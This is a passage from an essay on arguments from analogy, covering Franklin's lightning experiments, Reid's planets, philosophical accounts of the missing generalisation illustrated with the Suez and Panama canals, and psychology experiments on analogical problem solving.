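Letters appended to Franklin's own describe what happened next. The French naturalist Dalibard set up a pointed iron bar, forty feet high, in a garden at Marly near Paris. On 10 May 1752, while Dalibard was away, a storm cloud passed over it, and a retired dragoon named Coiffier drew sparks from the bar. The local prior came running through the hail, followed by villagers who thought lightning had killed Coiffier. The prior drew more sparks and reported that they smelled of sulphur. Dalibard told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that Franklin's idea was no longer a conjecture.

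The sparks showed that storm clouds are electrically charged. They showed less about the effect of a pointed tip, since nobody at Marly had put up a blunt bar for comparison. The analogy was a poor guide on that question. When the physicist Charles Moore and his colleagues set up sharp and blunt rods on a mountain in New Mexico more than two centuries later, lightning struck twelve of the blunt rods over seven years and none of the sharp ones.

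Reid's argument for life on other planets also rests on a list of likenesses, but a much weaker one. The list includes orbits, rotation, moons, sunlight and gravity, but the last two add little to the first, because anything that orbits the sun is subject to its gravity and gets some of its light. We can also use Mercury as Harry. It has everything on the list except a moon, but it has almost no air and its surface is hot enough by day to melt lead.

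Franklin's list has some overlap too, since any strong enough discharge will melt, burn and kill. But it also includes light, sound, smell and conduction, which nobody at the time had reason to expect together unless lightning and the electrical fluid were the same thing. If they were, they would share countless other features. Read describes Mill's distinction between classes such as red things, whose members share only one or a few features, and *natural kinds* such as gold, whose members share a great many. Franklin's likenesses were evidence that lightning and the electrical fluid belonged to one natural kind, whereas Reid's were evidence that Mars is a planet. Everyone already knew that, and planets do not form a kind whose members can be expected to be alike in whether they have life.

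Logicians have disagreed about Reid's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" because it claimed so little, while Mill seems to have rejected it because we are so ignorant of the planets. Textbooks recommend the rules behind both verdicts, that a weaker conclusion needs less support and that an analogy is weaker the less we know about the two things being compared.

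Mill's objection was that the few properties of the planets that we know are a tiny fraction of those we don't. The 20-feature example shows why this matters. If those are all the features there are, and the source and target share every one, the list certainly includes the 3 that matter. But if there are 200 features and the arguer has compared only 20, the chance of including all 3 is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{3}}{\binom{200}{3}}\approx 0.0009,$$

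even though all 20 of them agree. The target may still match the source in the 180 features that nobody has checked, but the list gives no direct evidence that it does. Mill's objection has some force against Franklin as well, because nobody in 1749 knew much about lightning. Franklin could at least test his conclusion, while Reid had no way to visit Mars.

### Why counting fails

The simplest rule for judging an analogy is that every likeness adds support for the conclusion and every difference takes some away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects a version of this rule because it gives some support to almost any analogy. Hume came close to the rule in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, where he wrote that any departure from the similarity of the cases weakens the evidence proportionately.

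Achinstein's swans and line segments are a counterexample. "Has the same colour as" and "has the same length as" share their basic logical rules, and anyone can produce more likenesses by proving theorems from those rules, such as that both relations divide their objects into classes that never overlap. However long the list grows, it doesn't help the argument, because we know beforehand that these likenesses, though real, have nothing to do with whether things gather in groups.

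The philosopher W. V. Quine had a more general doubt, which he set out in a 1969 essay on natural kinds. To count shared properties, we first have to decide what counts as a property. Suppose that for any set of things, there is the property of belonging to it. Morphine, meperidine and a teaspoon form eight sets, including the empty one. Morphine and meperidine are together in two of them, the pair of drugs and the set of all three things. But morphine and the teaspoon are also together in two, and so are meperidine and the teaspoon. In general, among $n$ things, any two belong together to exactly

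$$2^{\,n-2}$$

sets, whichever two we choose. By this count, everything is equally similar to everything else.

Nobody thinks that "is either morphine or a teaspoon" is a property worth counting, but Quine's point was that we need a way to exclude it before we start, because counting can't do that. He thought that people are born with a rough sense of which likenesses matter, and that natural selection had shaped it, since animals that generalised badly tended to die before they could breed. The sciences then improve on that sense, as when chemists use composition to distinguish substances that look and feel alike. This would also explain why Russell's assumption about relevant features often holds, since the features that people notice and have words for have been useful before, though mostly for everyday purposes.

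Some psychologists have proposed counting shared relations rather than simple features. Gentner (1982), in *Structure-Mapping*, points out that 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and equally as 200 is to 400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. The analogy depends on the relation of doubling. In the theory Gentner developed from such examples, an analogy is better the more it matches whole systems of connected relations.

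A closer match can make an argument from analogy worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes that live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that there could be simple life on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than Mars did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, and the Antarctic microbes survive despite it, so ancient Mars is the better place to expect life. The shared cold makes the match closer but counts against life on Mars today.

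### Hesse's causal condition

Mary Hesse's answer was that in an acceptable scientific analogy, the shared features must be causally related to the projected feature in the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation could hold in the target. This explains what is wrong with the swans and the lines. The logic of "same colour as" isn't what makes swans of one colour flock together. Hesse's requirement also gives the right answer about the Antarctic cold, provided we ask whether a cause helps or hinders.

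Hesse had two further conditions. The source and target must have some observable likenesses, such as the one between an echo and a reflection, which people noticed long before they had a theory of sound or light. The target must also not be known to lack anything *essential* to the source. For example, physicists modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid until they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Hesse thought this made the analogy unacceptable.

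The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds all three conditions too strict. Mathematicians argue well from rectangles to boxes, though nothing about a rectangle causes the square to have the largest area for a given perimeter. Rectangles and boxes also differ in their number of dimensions, which looks essential, so we can't say what is essential until we know what the argument is for. Franklin knew that his twelve likenesses and attraction to points went together in the laboratory, but he knew of no causal link between them.

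The objection from Franklin depends on what "causal" means. Hesse also described the requirement as "a tendency to co-occurrence", and Franklin's evidence met that. But if features only have to occur together in the source, the condition excludes very little, because all the features of a single case occur together in it. Moonlight and inhabitants occur together on Earth, for example, but a tendency would require them to occur together in other cases as well. Reid had only one inhabited planet to learn from, while Franklin had many sparks, jars and rubbed tubes.

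Paul Bartha's looser version still requires a link but allows different kinds. The arguer has to state how the shared features are connected to the projected one in the source, whether by a cause, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference in a feature it depends on. In the rectangle example, the arguer would write out the proof and check whether each step has a counterpart for boxes. With Reid's planets, the arguer would ask what each item on the list has to do with life. Sunlight is the main item with an obvious connection, and Mercury gets nearly seven times as much of it as the Earth does.

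## Finding the missing generalisation, and when it cannot be found

Bartha expects people who argue by analogy to state how the shared features are connected to the projected one. People who argue from a precedent rarely do this, and most investors in the Panama Canal probably never tried. Anyone who wants to check such an argument has to reconstruct the general claim it depends on, which takes five steps.

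1. List the features that the source and the target share.
2. Write down the narrowest general claim that would carry the conclusion from one to the other.
3. Look for other cases that fit the claim, and see whether they have the projected feature.
4. Revise the claim in the light of those cases, and check that it still covers the target.
5. Ask whether the source case still contributes anything.

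The narrowest claim is that whatever has *all* the shared features also has the projected one. Agassi's argument about Harry shows that the arguer is committed to at least this claim. But often only the source and the target have every feature on the list, so there is no other case to test the claim on. The critic then has to drop the features that seem least likely to matter, until the claim covers other cases. If one of those cases lacks the projected feature, the critic has dropped too many features and must restore at least one.

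Waller, in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, makes a revision of this kind using Thomson's violinist. Most readers think they would be entitled to unhook themselves. Waller first suggests this is because nobody has to save a life if they have done nothing to take on that obligation. The philosopher John Martin Fischer devised another case that fits this principle. You have arranged to spend nine months alone in a remote mountain cabin, and as winter approaches, a stranger who has been robbed and left to die by kidnappers knocks at the door. You did nothing to take on an obligation to the stranger either, but most people think it would be wrong to send them away. So Waller narrows the principle: nobody has to let another person *use their body* to stay alive if they have done nothing to take on that obligation. This still covers the violinist and a pregnancy that results from rape, but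 not the stranger.

The violinist case passes the fifth step for readers who came to accept the principle by thinking about the case. A reader who already believed the principle could have applied it directly to pregnancy.

Fischer could make up a cabin because Thomson's argument is what Govier calls an *a priori* analogy. Its conclusion is a decision about how to treat or describe something, and no future observation could settle whether it is right. Govier calls the other kind *inductive*, though Guarini (2004), in *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments*, prefers the clearer name *predictive*. Govier's example is the argument that citizens' movements could abolish war because they abolished slavery. That argument depends on whether people really did abolish slavery, whether citizens' movements had a large part in it, and whether the two institutions resist reform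 in similar ways. Guarini points out that even a predictive analogy can start from an imaginary case, as when physicists predict how real gases behave from a model of perfectly elastic particles. But the cases that *test* a prediction have to be real, so an investor in 1880 could not rely on an invented canal.

### Suez and Panama

Ferdinand de Lesseps, a former diplomat with no engineering training, opened the Suez Canal in 1869. It ran for about 160 kilometres through flat desert, at sea level and without locks. In May 1879 he presided over a congress in Paris that voted, by 74 to 8, for another sea-level canal, at Panama. It would be half as long, but its route passed through hills more than 100 metres above the sea and repeatedly crossed the Chagres, a river that could rise ten metres in a flood.

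About 100,000 people subscribed for shares in the French Panama Canal company in December 1880. The company stopped payments eight years later, having spent well over a billion francs, much of it from small investors. Historians usually estimate that some 20,000 workers had died, most of them from yellow fever and malaria.

In 1880 an investor could have listed ten likenesses between the two projects: the same promoter, a narrow neck of land between two seas, a plan without locks, a long voyage saved, a hot climate, a 99-year concession from a foreign government, a private company, money from small French savers, steam-powered machinery, and experts who said it couldn't be done. Only Suez and Panama had all ten, so the narrowest claim was impossible to test. These are some of the claims that remain after dropping most of the list:

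| Possible generalisation | What people could check in 1880 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever de Lesseps undertakes is likely to succeed. | Suez had succeeded, but his diplomatic mission to Rome in 1849 ended in an official censure, and his 1873 plan for a railway from Russia to India came to nothing. | doubtful |
| Whatever canal de Lesseps undertakes is likely to succeed. | Suez was the only one. | untested |
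| A canal that saves ships a long or dangerous voyage repays its builders. | Scotland's Caledonian Canal, open since 1822, had never come close to paying for itself. | false |
| With enough money and machinery, a company can dig a sea-level canal through any isthmus. | Nobody had dug one through high ground. | untested |
| A company can afford to dig a sea-level canal through low, dry ground where disease does not keep killing the workers. | Suez fitted. Panama was high and wet, and the railway there, finished in 1855, had cost thousands of lives. | plausible, but does not cover Panama |

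The first claim is the loose generalisation that Sidgwick attributed to the investors. Two failures weaken a claim about what is likely, but they don't refute it. Its defenders could fairly reply that Rome was a matter of diplomacy and that nobody ever started the railway. Sidgwick calls this "closer specification of the rule", but it leads to the second claim, which has a single instance. The last claim has the best support of the five, but it fails at the step where someone has to show that the target falls under the rule, which Kraus says modern reconstructions pass over.

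Some people saw this in time. At the Paris congress the French engineer Adolphe Godin de Lépinay proposed damming the Chagres to make a lake and lifting ships to it with locks, and he voted against the sea-level plan. The canal that the Americans opened in 1914 works much this way. De Lesseps's company accepted locks only in 1887, when it was nearly out of money. Nobody in 1880 could have known how badly the hillsides would slide into the cutting, and scientists established only around 1900 that mosquitoes carry the two diseases that killed most of the workers. But an investor could have learned that the railway workers had died of these fevers without knowing how people caught them.

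Suez still showed that de Lesseps could raise money and hold a company together against political opposition. It had also cost about twice the original estimate, which was a reason to distrust the estimates for Panama. But a survey of the isthmus was far better evidence of whether anyone could dig a canal there.

The reconstruction may still miss what persuaded the investors. An earlier share offering, in August 1879, had sold less than a tenth of the shares after hostile press coverage. The company then paid newspapers for favourable coverage, and the second offering sold out. The resemblance to Suez was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

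### What a single success leaves open

Suppose that some combination of the ten shared features was enough to make Suez succeed. Call this combination the *ground* of its success. Any of the ten features might belong to it, so the number of possible grounds is

$$2^{10}-1=1023,$$

where the 1 is the combination with no features in it. Suez alone can't tell us which of these is right, because it had all ten features.

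Now suppose that a second canal succeeds and has exactly five of the ten features. If both canals succeeded for the same reason, that reason must be some combination of those five features, which leaves $2^5-1=31$ possibilities. But if cheap labour accounted for one success and a government subsidy for the other, the five shared features may include neither.

If a canal with nine of the ten features fails, none of the 511 combinations of those nine can be enough for success, which leaves the 512 that include the missing feature. A failed canal with only five of the features would rule out just 31. The most useful failures are therefore those that resemble the source most, while the most useful successes are those that resemble it least. Mill's methods of agreement and difference are based on the same contrast.

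A second success with all ten features would leave all 1,023 possibilities open. Keynes made the general point in *The Value of Multiplication of Instances, or Pure Induction*, a chapter of the *Treatise*. He wrote that if Hume's hundred instances really were no different from the first, Hume would be right to wonder how they could strengthen the argument. In practice, instances nearly always differ in some known or suspected way. Keynes held that a new instance is valuable only because it may remove an unessential resemblance among the earlier ones.

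"Only" seems too strong, since several red marbles from one bag can show that the bag is probably uniform, even if the draws were alike in every way anyone could notice. Keynes also allowed that repetition can help. A passage that circulates separately as *Pure Induction* (1920) gives two conditions. There must already be some appreciable probability, from another source, that the generalisation is true. And if it is false, there must be some real uncertainty about whether the next instance will conform to it. Let $p$ be the probability that it is true, and let $q$ be the chance that each new instance conforms if it is false. If those chances are independent, then after $n$ further successes the probability that it is true is

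$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q^{\,n}}.$$

If $p=0.1$, five more successes raise it to 0.78 when $q=0.5$, but only to 0.105 when $q=0.99$. A near copy of an earlier success was almost bound to succeed whether or not the generalisation is true, so its $q$ is close to 1. An instance that differs in many ways could more easily have failed, so its success usually adds much more support than a repetition does, though repetition can add some.

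### Whether the generalisation is a premise

A critic who finds a suitable generalisation still has to decide whether it was part of the original argument. Govier's 1989 survey on a priori analogies compares the views of Wisdom and Barker, the philosophers W. H. Shaw and L. R. Ashley, the logicians David Hitchcock and Derek Allen, and Govier herself.

| Who | Does the argument need a universal claim? |
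|---|---|
| Wisdom and Barker | No. People know about cases before they know rules, and can reason directly from one case to another. |
| Shaw and Ashley | No, but only because our theories are incomplete. A full theory would supply the rule, and nobody would need the analogy. |
| Govier | Some such claim must be true if the argument is right, but it is an implication of the argument and not a premise. |
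| Hitchcock | Yes, as a background assumption that allows for exceptions. |
| Allen | Yes, as an unstated premise. |

Shaw and Ashley's view would fit Priestley's argument about electricity well, because the theorem about hollow shells eventually made the comparison with gravity unnecessary. Govier doubts that a priori analogies will become unnecessary in the same way, since she doesn't expect anyone ever to spell out all the features that matter.

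The answer affects what a critic may attack. John Locke argued that an unjust conqueror gains no right over the people he conquers, just as a robber who breaks into a house and forces the owner at dagger-point to sign over the estate gains no title to it. Govier tries adding the premise that promises made under force give no rights. The conclusion would then follow, but the premise is easy to refute. If a country starts a war of aggression, loses, and signs a treaty promising to pay for the damage, it makes the promise under force, yet its victims surely have a right to the money.

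The counterexample does not weaken Locke's comparison, because the robber and the conqueror are both in the wrong and the victims of aggression are not. A critic who rejected the argument because of the counterexample would be rejecting it for a premise it never relied on, which is Govier's reason for keeping such claims out of the premises. But the premise is much better if it is revised to say that promises extorted by *unlawful* force give no rights, and "unlawful" is Locke's own word. The example is therefore a good reason to revise a premise before rejecting an argument, but a weaker reason to think that the right premise cannot be found.

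Revising the premise can also show that the argument is at fault. Govier quotes a letter to a Catholic magazine claiming that smoking is no more a sin than wearing spike heels, which are also bad for your health and ruin other people's floors. To conclude that smoking is not a sin, the writer needs the premise that nothing that endangers your health and damages other people's property is a sin. A drunk driver who hits a parked car is a counterexample. The obvious repair is to say that such things are not *necessarily* sins. This is true, but it supports only the conclusion that smoking is not necessarily a sin, and the writer claimed more.

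Govier defends her position with the principle of charity in interpretation. We shouldn't attribute an implausible claim to people without good evidence that they meant it, and the universal claim is often less plausible than the conclusion. Allen objected that this confuses logic with epistemology, the study of knowledge. In his view, logic determines which premises an argument contains, whether or not anyone could know them to be true. Govier replied that reconstructing an argument means interpreting somebody's words, so a premise's plausibility is relevant to whether they meant it.

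Shecaira (2013), in *Analogical Arguments in Ethics and Law*, would use charity only when the words fit two interpretations equally well. In Shecaira's view, people who list the likenesses they consider relevant have already revealed the general claim they rely on, even if a later counterexample shows that they were wrong to rely on it. Shecaira accepts that a *bare* analogy, which says only that one thing is like another, doesn't reveal such a claim, and considers bare analogies defective. Bermejo-Luque (2014), in *Deduction without dogmas*, objects that this standard would condemn many good arguments. She also doubts that a list of likenesses settles as much as Shecaira thinks, because a critic can accept every likeness on it and still deny that they make the two things similar in the way that matters.

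Waller takes the principle to be part of the argument from the start, and thinks that a good analogy reminds people of a principle they already hold. Guarini replies with an imaginary conversation in which Jack rejects the principle that nobody has to sustain a life that became dependent on them through force. Jack changes his mind only after Jill tells him about Thomson's violinist. Jill can't have reminded him of the principle, because he didn't hold it. Guarini has taught Thomson's paper many times and reports that some students are like Jack. Others change their minds about abortion after rape but refuse to endorse any principle, in some cases because they suspect that every principle has exceptions.

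Guarini also describes an analogy that doesn't settle how either case should be decided. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a court dismissed a suit by Black women because the law named race and sex as grounds of discrimination but did not mention the two combined. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw pointed out that white men who sue for reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, and that no court had dismissed their suits for that reason. She concluded that courts should either hear both kinds of suit or dismiss both. Guarini is right that this argument doesn't fit Waller's scheme, which starts from an agreed verdict on one case. But it still involves a general claim, the determination rule that courts should treat suits combining race and sex the same way, whoever brings them.

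The objection Guarini considers most serious is that some analogies are stronger than others, while a deduction either works or doesn't. Shecaira answers by dividing the argument into two steps, much as Aristotle did. Only the step from the principle to the target is a deduction. The step from the source case to the principle can vary in strength, and is stronger if the principle is clear, gives acceptable results in other cases and would have good consequences if people generally followed it. This division also deals with a point Botting (2018) counts against deductive accounts in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, that further source cases seem to add force. In the canal example, the second success strengthens the step to the principle by reducing the possible grounds from 1,023 to 31.

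More recently, Botting (2021), in *Deductive analogy defended*, argues that Shecaira's version changes Waller's argument. In Shecaira's version, the source case is no longer needed once someone has established the principle. Waller's conclusion was that *consistency* requires people who accept one verdict to accept the other. If your reason for accepting the verdict on the violinist applies equally to pregnancy after rape, rejecting the same verdict there is inconsistent, whether or not the reason is a good one. This argument still needs the source case, because your verdict on it is half of the inconsistency. But the conclusion is weaker, since you could restore consistency by changing your mind about the violinist. Consistency is also of little use to investors, who need to know whether anyone can build the canal.

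Whether an argument by analogy needs a universal premise is still debated. Liao (2024), in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*, takes as fundamental a scheme by Douglas Walton and colleagues that has no such premise. In that scheme, two cases are generally similar, something is true in the first, and so it is true in the second. The choice is easier for people constructing their own arguments. Shecaira (2018), in *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction*, recommends that they offer deductively valid arguments with plausible premises. They know what they mean, so they don't need charity to interpret themselves, and a stated generalisation gives their opponents something definite to test.

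### When the search works

The missing generalisation is easiest to find when people know what causes the projected feature. Engineers in 1880 knew that the cost of a cutting depends on how much rock and earth has to be dug out. They could therefore tell, without comparing dozens of canals, that the height of the ground was relevant and the nationality of the shareholders was not.

The missing generalisation is also easier to find when there are few plausible candidates and many varied cases to test them on. Govier quotes a newspaper letter pointing out that smokers wouldn't eat half-chewed food from someone else's plate, yet expect non-smokers to inhale smoke from their lungs. Govier tries the premise that no one should expect others to take in substances that somebody else has partly used and contaminated. This is too broad, because everyone in a crowded room breathes air that has been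 in other people's lungs. There are two obvious ways to narrow it, because the writer may object to smoke as disgusting or as harmful. We could find out which by asking whether the writer would ban a foul-smelling but harmless vapour, or a poisonous gas with no smell. If the writer would ban only the gas, the argument is about harm.

Sidgwick describes judgments that rest on a generalisation people can't fully state. They recognise a friend in the distance, or the right key on a bunch, by marks they can't fully describe. Many beliefs that are more open to dispute, such as distrust of a political opponent, are similar, and the reasons people give for them are only a fraction of those that moved them. Discussion can then reach a deadlock, with one side demanding a complete explanation and the other claiming an insight too subtle to put into words. Sidgwick warns critics against holding people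 to the literal wording of an incomplete reason, which is unfair, and against letting a hidden assumption pass unexamined, which is too generous.

Open-ended exceptions cause a different problem. Extravagance leads to ruin, but not when the spending keeps up a trader's credit or protects someone's health, and nobody could complete the list. Hitchcock's version of the generalisation has a place for such exceptions. With $T$ for the type of thing, $E$ for the exceptional circumstances and $W$ for the verdict, it is

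$$\forall x\,\bigl(T(x)\wedge\neg E(x)\rightarrow W(x)\bigr).$$

If arguers can add exceptions to $E$ whenever they meet a counterexample, no case can refute the claim. The claim is testable only if they say what counts as an exception before they know how the case turned out.

Finally, there may be no second case. Then nobody can carry out the third step properly, however clearly they think about it.

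### Whether to trust a generalisation nobody can state

Waller thinks that if people disagree about an analogy and nobody can state the principle behind it, they can only repeat their conflicting intuitions. Shecaira likewise thinks that a bare analogy does little to persuade an audience that doesn't already share the arguer's intuitions, though it may start a conversation. Govier replies that we can often judge an argument without the general claim, by looking for differences between the two cases that undermine the conclusion.

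The canal example gives Govier some support. All 1,023 possible grounds consist of features that Panama shared with Suez. If any one of them had been enough for success, Panama would have succeeded too, so the investors didn't need to know which one it was. The danger was that the ground included a feature that Suez had and Panama lacked. Suppose we add five such features: low ground, a dry climate, mostly soft soil, no large river and little deadly disease. There are now $2^{15}-1=32{,}767$ possible grounds, and only 1,023 of them, about 3 per cent, consist entirely of shared features. But the combinations are not all equally likely. If a single feature was responsible, and each of the fifteen was equally likely to be it, the chance that Panama shared it would be two in three.

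So this conclusion can stand even if the arguer can't say which of the shared features matters, but confidence should fall if the arguer has no reason to think that the important features are among them. A known mechanism or a good record can provide such a reason. Sidgwick's doctor can't name the illness, but if the doctor's earlier forecasts about similar patients usually came true, the next one deserves some trust. When a rule has exceptions that nobody can list, confidence should fall roughly in line with how often they occur. A rule that fails one time in ten is still a useful guide to a case that looks ordinary.

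The investors in Panama didn't know what had made Suez succeed, and there were too few ship canals for anyone to have built a record of judging them reliably. De Lesseps first saw Panama at the end of December 1879, in the dry season, seven months after the congress had voted for his plan.

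## Experiments on how people reason from one example

Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general claim. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) quoted his question in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* and suggested that much of the answer is how variable people believe a kind of thing to be. They wanted to know what people, most of them untrained in statistics, actually infer from such an overhypothesis, whereas the marble example showed what people should infer.

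In one experiment, 46 students at the University of Michigan imagined exploring a little-known island in the Pacific. They come across a shreeble (the bird that Davies later borrowed), which is blue and nests in a eucalyptus tree. A man from a tribe called the Barratos is obese and has brown skin. A sample of a rare element, floridium, burns with a green flame and conducts electricity. The students estimated what percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos and floridium samples would have each property, and gave their reasons. Some read about one case of each kind, some about three and some about twenty, and all the cases of a kind had the same properties.

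For both properties of floridium and for the skin colour of the tribe, the most common estimate was 100 per cent, even after one case. On average, one case of these three properties led to higher estimates than twenty cases of the other three. Extra cases clearly raised the estimates for obesity, as extra marbles should when the bag may be mixed. The reasons fit this pattern too:

| Property | Students who said the kind was uniform | Their average estimate | Students who said it varied | Their average estimate |
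|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Barratos are brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

(The other students gave reasons of neither type, many of them tautologies.)

The students wrote down each reason after making the estimate, so they could have invented it to justify a guess. A second study dealt with this by changing the belief before the estimate. 115 Michigan students watched videos in which a student made a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people, and then estimated how many of 100 participants had chosen the same way. Half had first listed the most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question, which would remind them how alike its students were. These viewers generalised more from the one student they saw.

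A single example can also convince people because they never think about variability. In a third study, 157 students advised a school-leaver called David on where to study. His friends at a small college were happy there, and his friends at an Ivy League university were not. David visited each for a day and liked the university but not the college. Of the students who read only this, 74 per cent recommended the university. Others also read that David had chosen what to see by dropping a pencil onto lists of classes and activities, and only 56 per cent of them recommended it. Choosing at random made David's visits better evidence, but it also reminded the students that a one-day visit is a small sample.

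### The general and the tumour

Nisbett and colleagues asked students to estimate percentages for a whole population, so the students had to generalise. To test whether people form a rule without being asked, an experimenter has to give them one case and see what they do with another.

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weak rays would harm neither. Few people think of the best solution unaided, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that they add up only where they meet.

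Before trying the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that a large force would set off the explosives but a small group could pass safely. The general divides the army into small groups, which march down different roads and arrive at the same time.

In one experiment, students could look back at the story and knew that it might help. Of the 47 who read it, 76 per cent proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8 per cent of the 50 who read no story. Another group read about a general who divides the army in the same way, but to put on a parade, and only 49 per cent of them found the solution. The story helped more when the general's problem resembled the doctor's, so the students were doing more than copying the idea of dividing something up.

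Far fewer students solved the puzzle when they had to notice the connection themselves. In another experiment, 27 people memorised three stories, of which only the one about the fortress was relevant, and then tried the puzzle. Twelve were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of them found the solution. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did, and two of those three said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups could recall about three quarters of the fortress story, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. When people read only the relevant story, about 40 per cent found the solution without a hint, and about three quarters had found it by the end.

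Readers' need for a hint counts against one version of the hidden-generalisation view. If they had drawn from the story the rule that a force too dangerous to send by one route can be split up and sent by several, they should hardly have needed a hint, because the tumour is an obvious instance of that rule. Most of them seem instead to have stored a story about a general, which they could reason from once somebody pointed them to it.

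They might still have formed the rule at that moment. Gick and Holyoak asked some students to think aloud, and what they said sounds more like Mill's account, in which people reason directly from one particular to another. One student, prompted to return to the story, noted that the general divides his army into small groups and immediately suggested attacking the tumour from many directions with weaker rays. Another compared the mines to the destruction of healthy tissue. Neither mentioned forces or targets in general. A third student, who had read a version in which the general knows of an unguarded road, did generalise, but too vaguely to help: the general had extra information, so perhaps the doctor needed some too. But people don't say everything they think, and some of the students complained that talking interfered with their thinking, so their silence about a rule is only weak evidence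 that they didn't have one.

### What a second story adds

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, tried to get people to extract the rule from a single story. Some readers summarised the story, some read a statement of the principle behind it, and some saw a diagram of it. None of this helped much, but giving people two stories worked better. The second story was about a fire chief who has neighbours surround a burning shed and throw their buckets of water all at once.

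Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, repeated the comparison with 77 students and separated two things that the earlier work had combined, reading two stories and comparing them. Everyone read two stories, but for half of the students only one was relevant. Some students also had to describe how the two stories were alike. These are the percentages who proposed converging rays:

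| Stories read | Before the hint | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two relevant, compared | 47% | 68% |
| Two relevant, not compared | 16% | 74% |
| One relevant, compared with an unrelated one | 16% | 53% |
| One relevant, not compared | 25% | 30% |

Before the hint, only the first group solved the puzzle clearly more often than the 10 per cent or so expected of people who had read no relevant story. After the hint, students who had read two relevant stories did about equally well whether or not they had compared them. So comparing the stories mainly helped people *notice* that the puzzle was of the same kind.

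These experiments provide some of the best evidence that people use a general idea when they reason from examples. In a later experiment with a delay of half an hour or a week, 6 of the 15 students who had compared the stories and mentioned a key part of the shared solution found it unaided, compared with 1 in 18 of those whose descriptions missed it. Better students might have both written better descriptions and solved more puzzles, but a similar difference appeared when students were randomly assigned to see the principle. In that experiment, also from 1983, 143 students read both stories, and for about half of them each story ended with a statement of the principle. Before any hint, 62 per cent of that half found the solution, compared with 40 per cent of the others. An online replication in 2018 with 175 people found lower rates but a similar gap, 39 per cent against 14.

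But students easily lost the general idea. When Catrambone and Holyoak put half an hour of unrelated questionnaires between the stories and the puzzle, the success rate before the hint fell to about 10 per cent, even among students who had compared the stories. Students needed much more help to retain the idea. In the final experiment, 23 students worked on three examples and answered detailed questions about what the solutions had in common. A week later, 74 per cent of them solved the puzzle without a hint, though its wording now mentioned that the rays had to reach the tumour all at once.

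Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, argue that comparing two examples to find what they share also makes it easier to remember past events with the same structure. But these experiments may underestimate how well people notice analogies. In 2020, Lucas Raynal, Evelyne Clément and Emmanuel Sander reported that people reading a new story were more often reminded of one with the same underlying structure than of one with only similar surface details.

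### Learning a scheme from one example

People can sometimes learn a rule from one story, even though they failed to get one from the general's story. Ahn, Mooney and colleagues (1987), in *Schema Acquisition from One Example*, gave students a story about four friends who each want to buy something expensive but can spare only $60 every three months. They draw lots, and every three months they all pay in and one takes the whole $240. Joe gets a car stereo straight away, while Jane has to wait until November for a CD player. This form of saving, which the paper calls a *kyeah*, is common in Korea, but none of the students whose results counted had heard of it.

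The researchers had worked out beforehand which details the scheme depends on. For example, everyone has to pay the same amount, and there must be as many payments as members. The names, shops and goods could vary. Eleven students wrote general descriptions of this scheme and two others, basing each description on a single story. They included 84 per cent of the necessary conditions, and generalised or left out 88 per cent of the details that could vary.

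In a second experiment, eight students read the stories and wrote new ones that used the same schemes. In one, business associates pooled $25,000 a month to buy a Porsche, a house in Switzerland, some land and a trip around the world. The new stories met 90 per cent of the necessary conditions. Stories by seven other students, who had read an abstract description of each scheme instead of an example, met 87 per cent. Students learned a scheme about as well from one example as from an abstract description, although these groups were very small.

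The students could do this because they already understood money, trust and fairness. Someone who knows why the scheme works can see that it would still work if the shop changed but would have problems if a member stopped paying. This is called *explanation-based* learning. Ahn, Brewer and Mooney (1992), in *Schema acquisition from a single example*, contrasted it with learning from what many examples have in common, which is more suitable when the learner has no relevant knowledge or there is nothing to explain. *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning* similarly reports that people who tried to explain what they saw used prior knowledge to judge how widely a pattern would hold, and relied on it less when they thought it was irrelevant to the category.

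The savings scheme was easier to generalise than the general's plan. The students were told to look for a general method, while most of Gick and Holyoak's readers were not. The students also had to apply the method only to another group of savers, whereas a rule that covers both the general and the doctor has to apply to soldiers and to rays.

### Whether people form the rule

These findings support the hidden-generalisation view in one respect. General beliefs about how much things vary affect how far people generalise from one case, and changing those beliefs changes the inference. People can also extract a rule from one example if they understand why it works, and having a rule makes them more likely to notice a distant case that falls under it.

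But the experiments count against the idea that people normally reach the new case by way of the rule. Most readers of the general's story didn't have a rule ready to use, yet they could solve the doctor's problem when told to use the story. Holyoak's chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Thinking and Reasoning* (2005) describes a different order from Aristotle's. People think of a source case, match its parts with those of the new case, and draw a conclusion. They may then form a more general idea that covers both, so the generalisation is often a result of the analogy.

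None of this refutes Agassi, whose argument was about what people are committed to and not about what they have in mind.

### How accurate forecasts from analogies are

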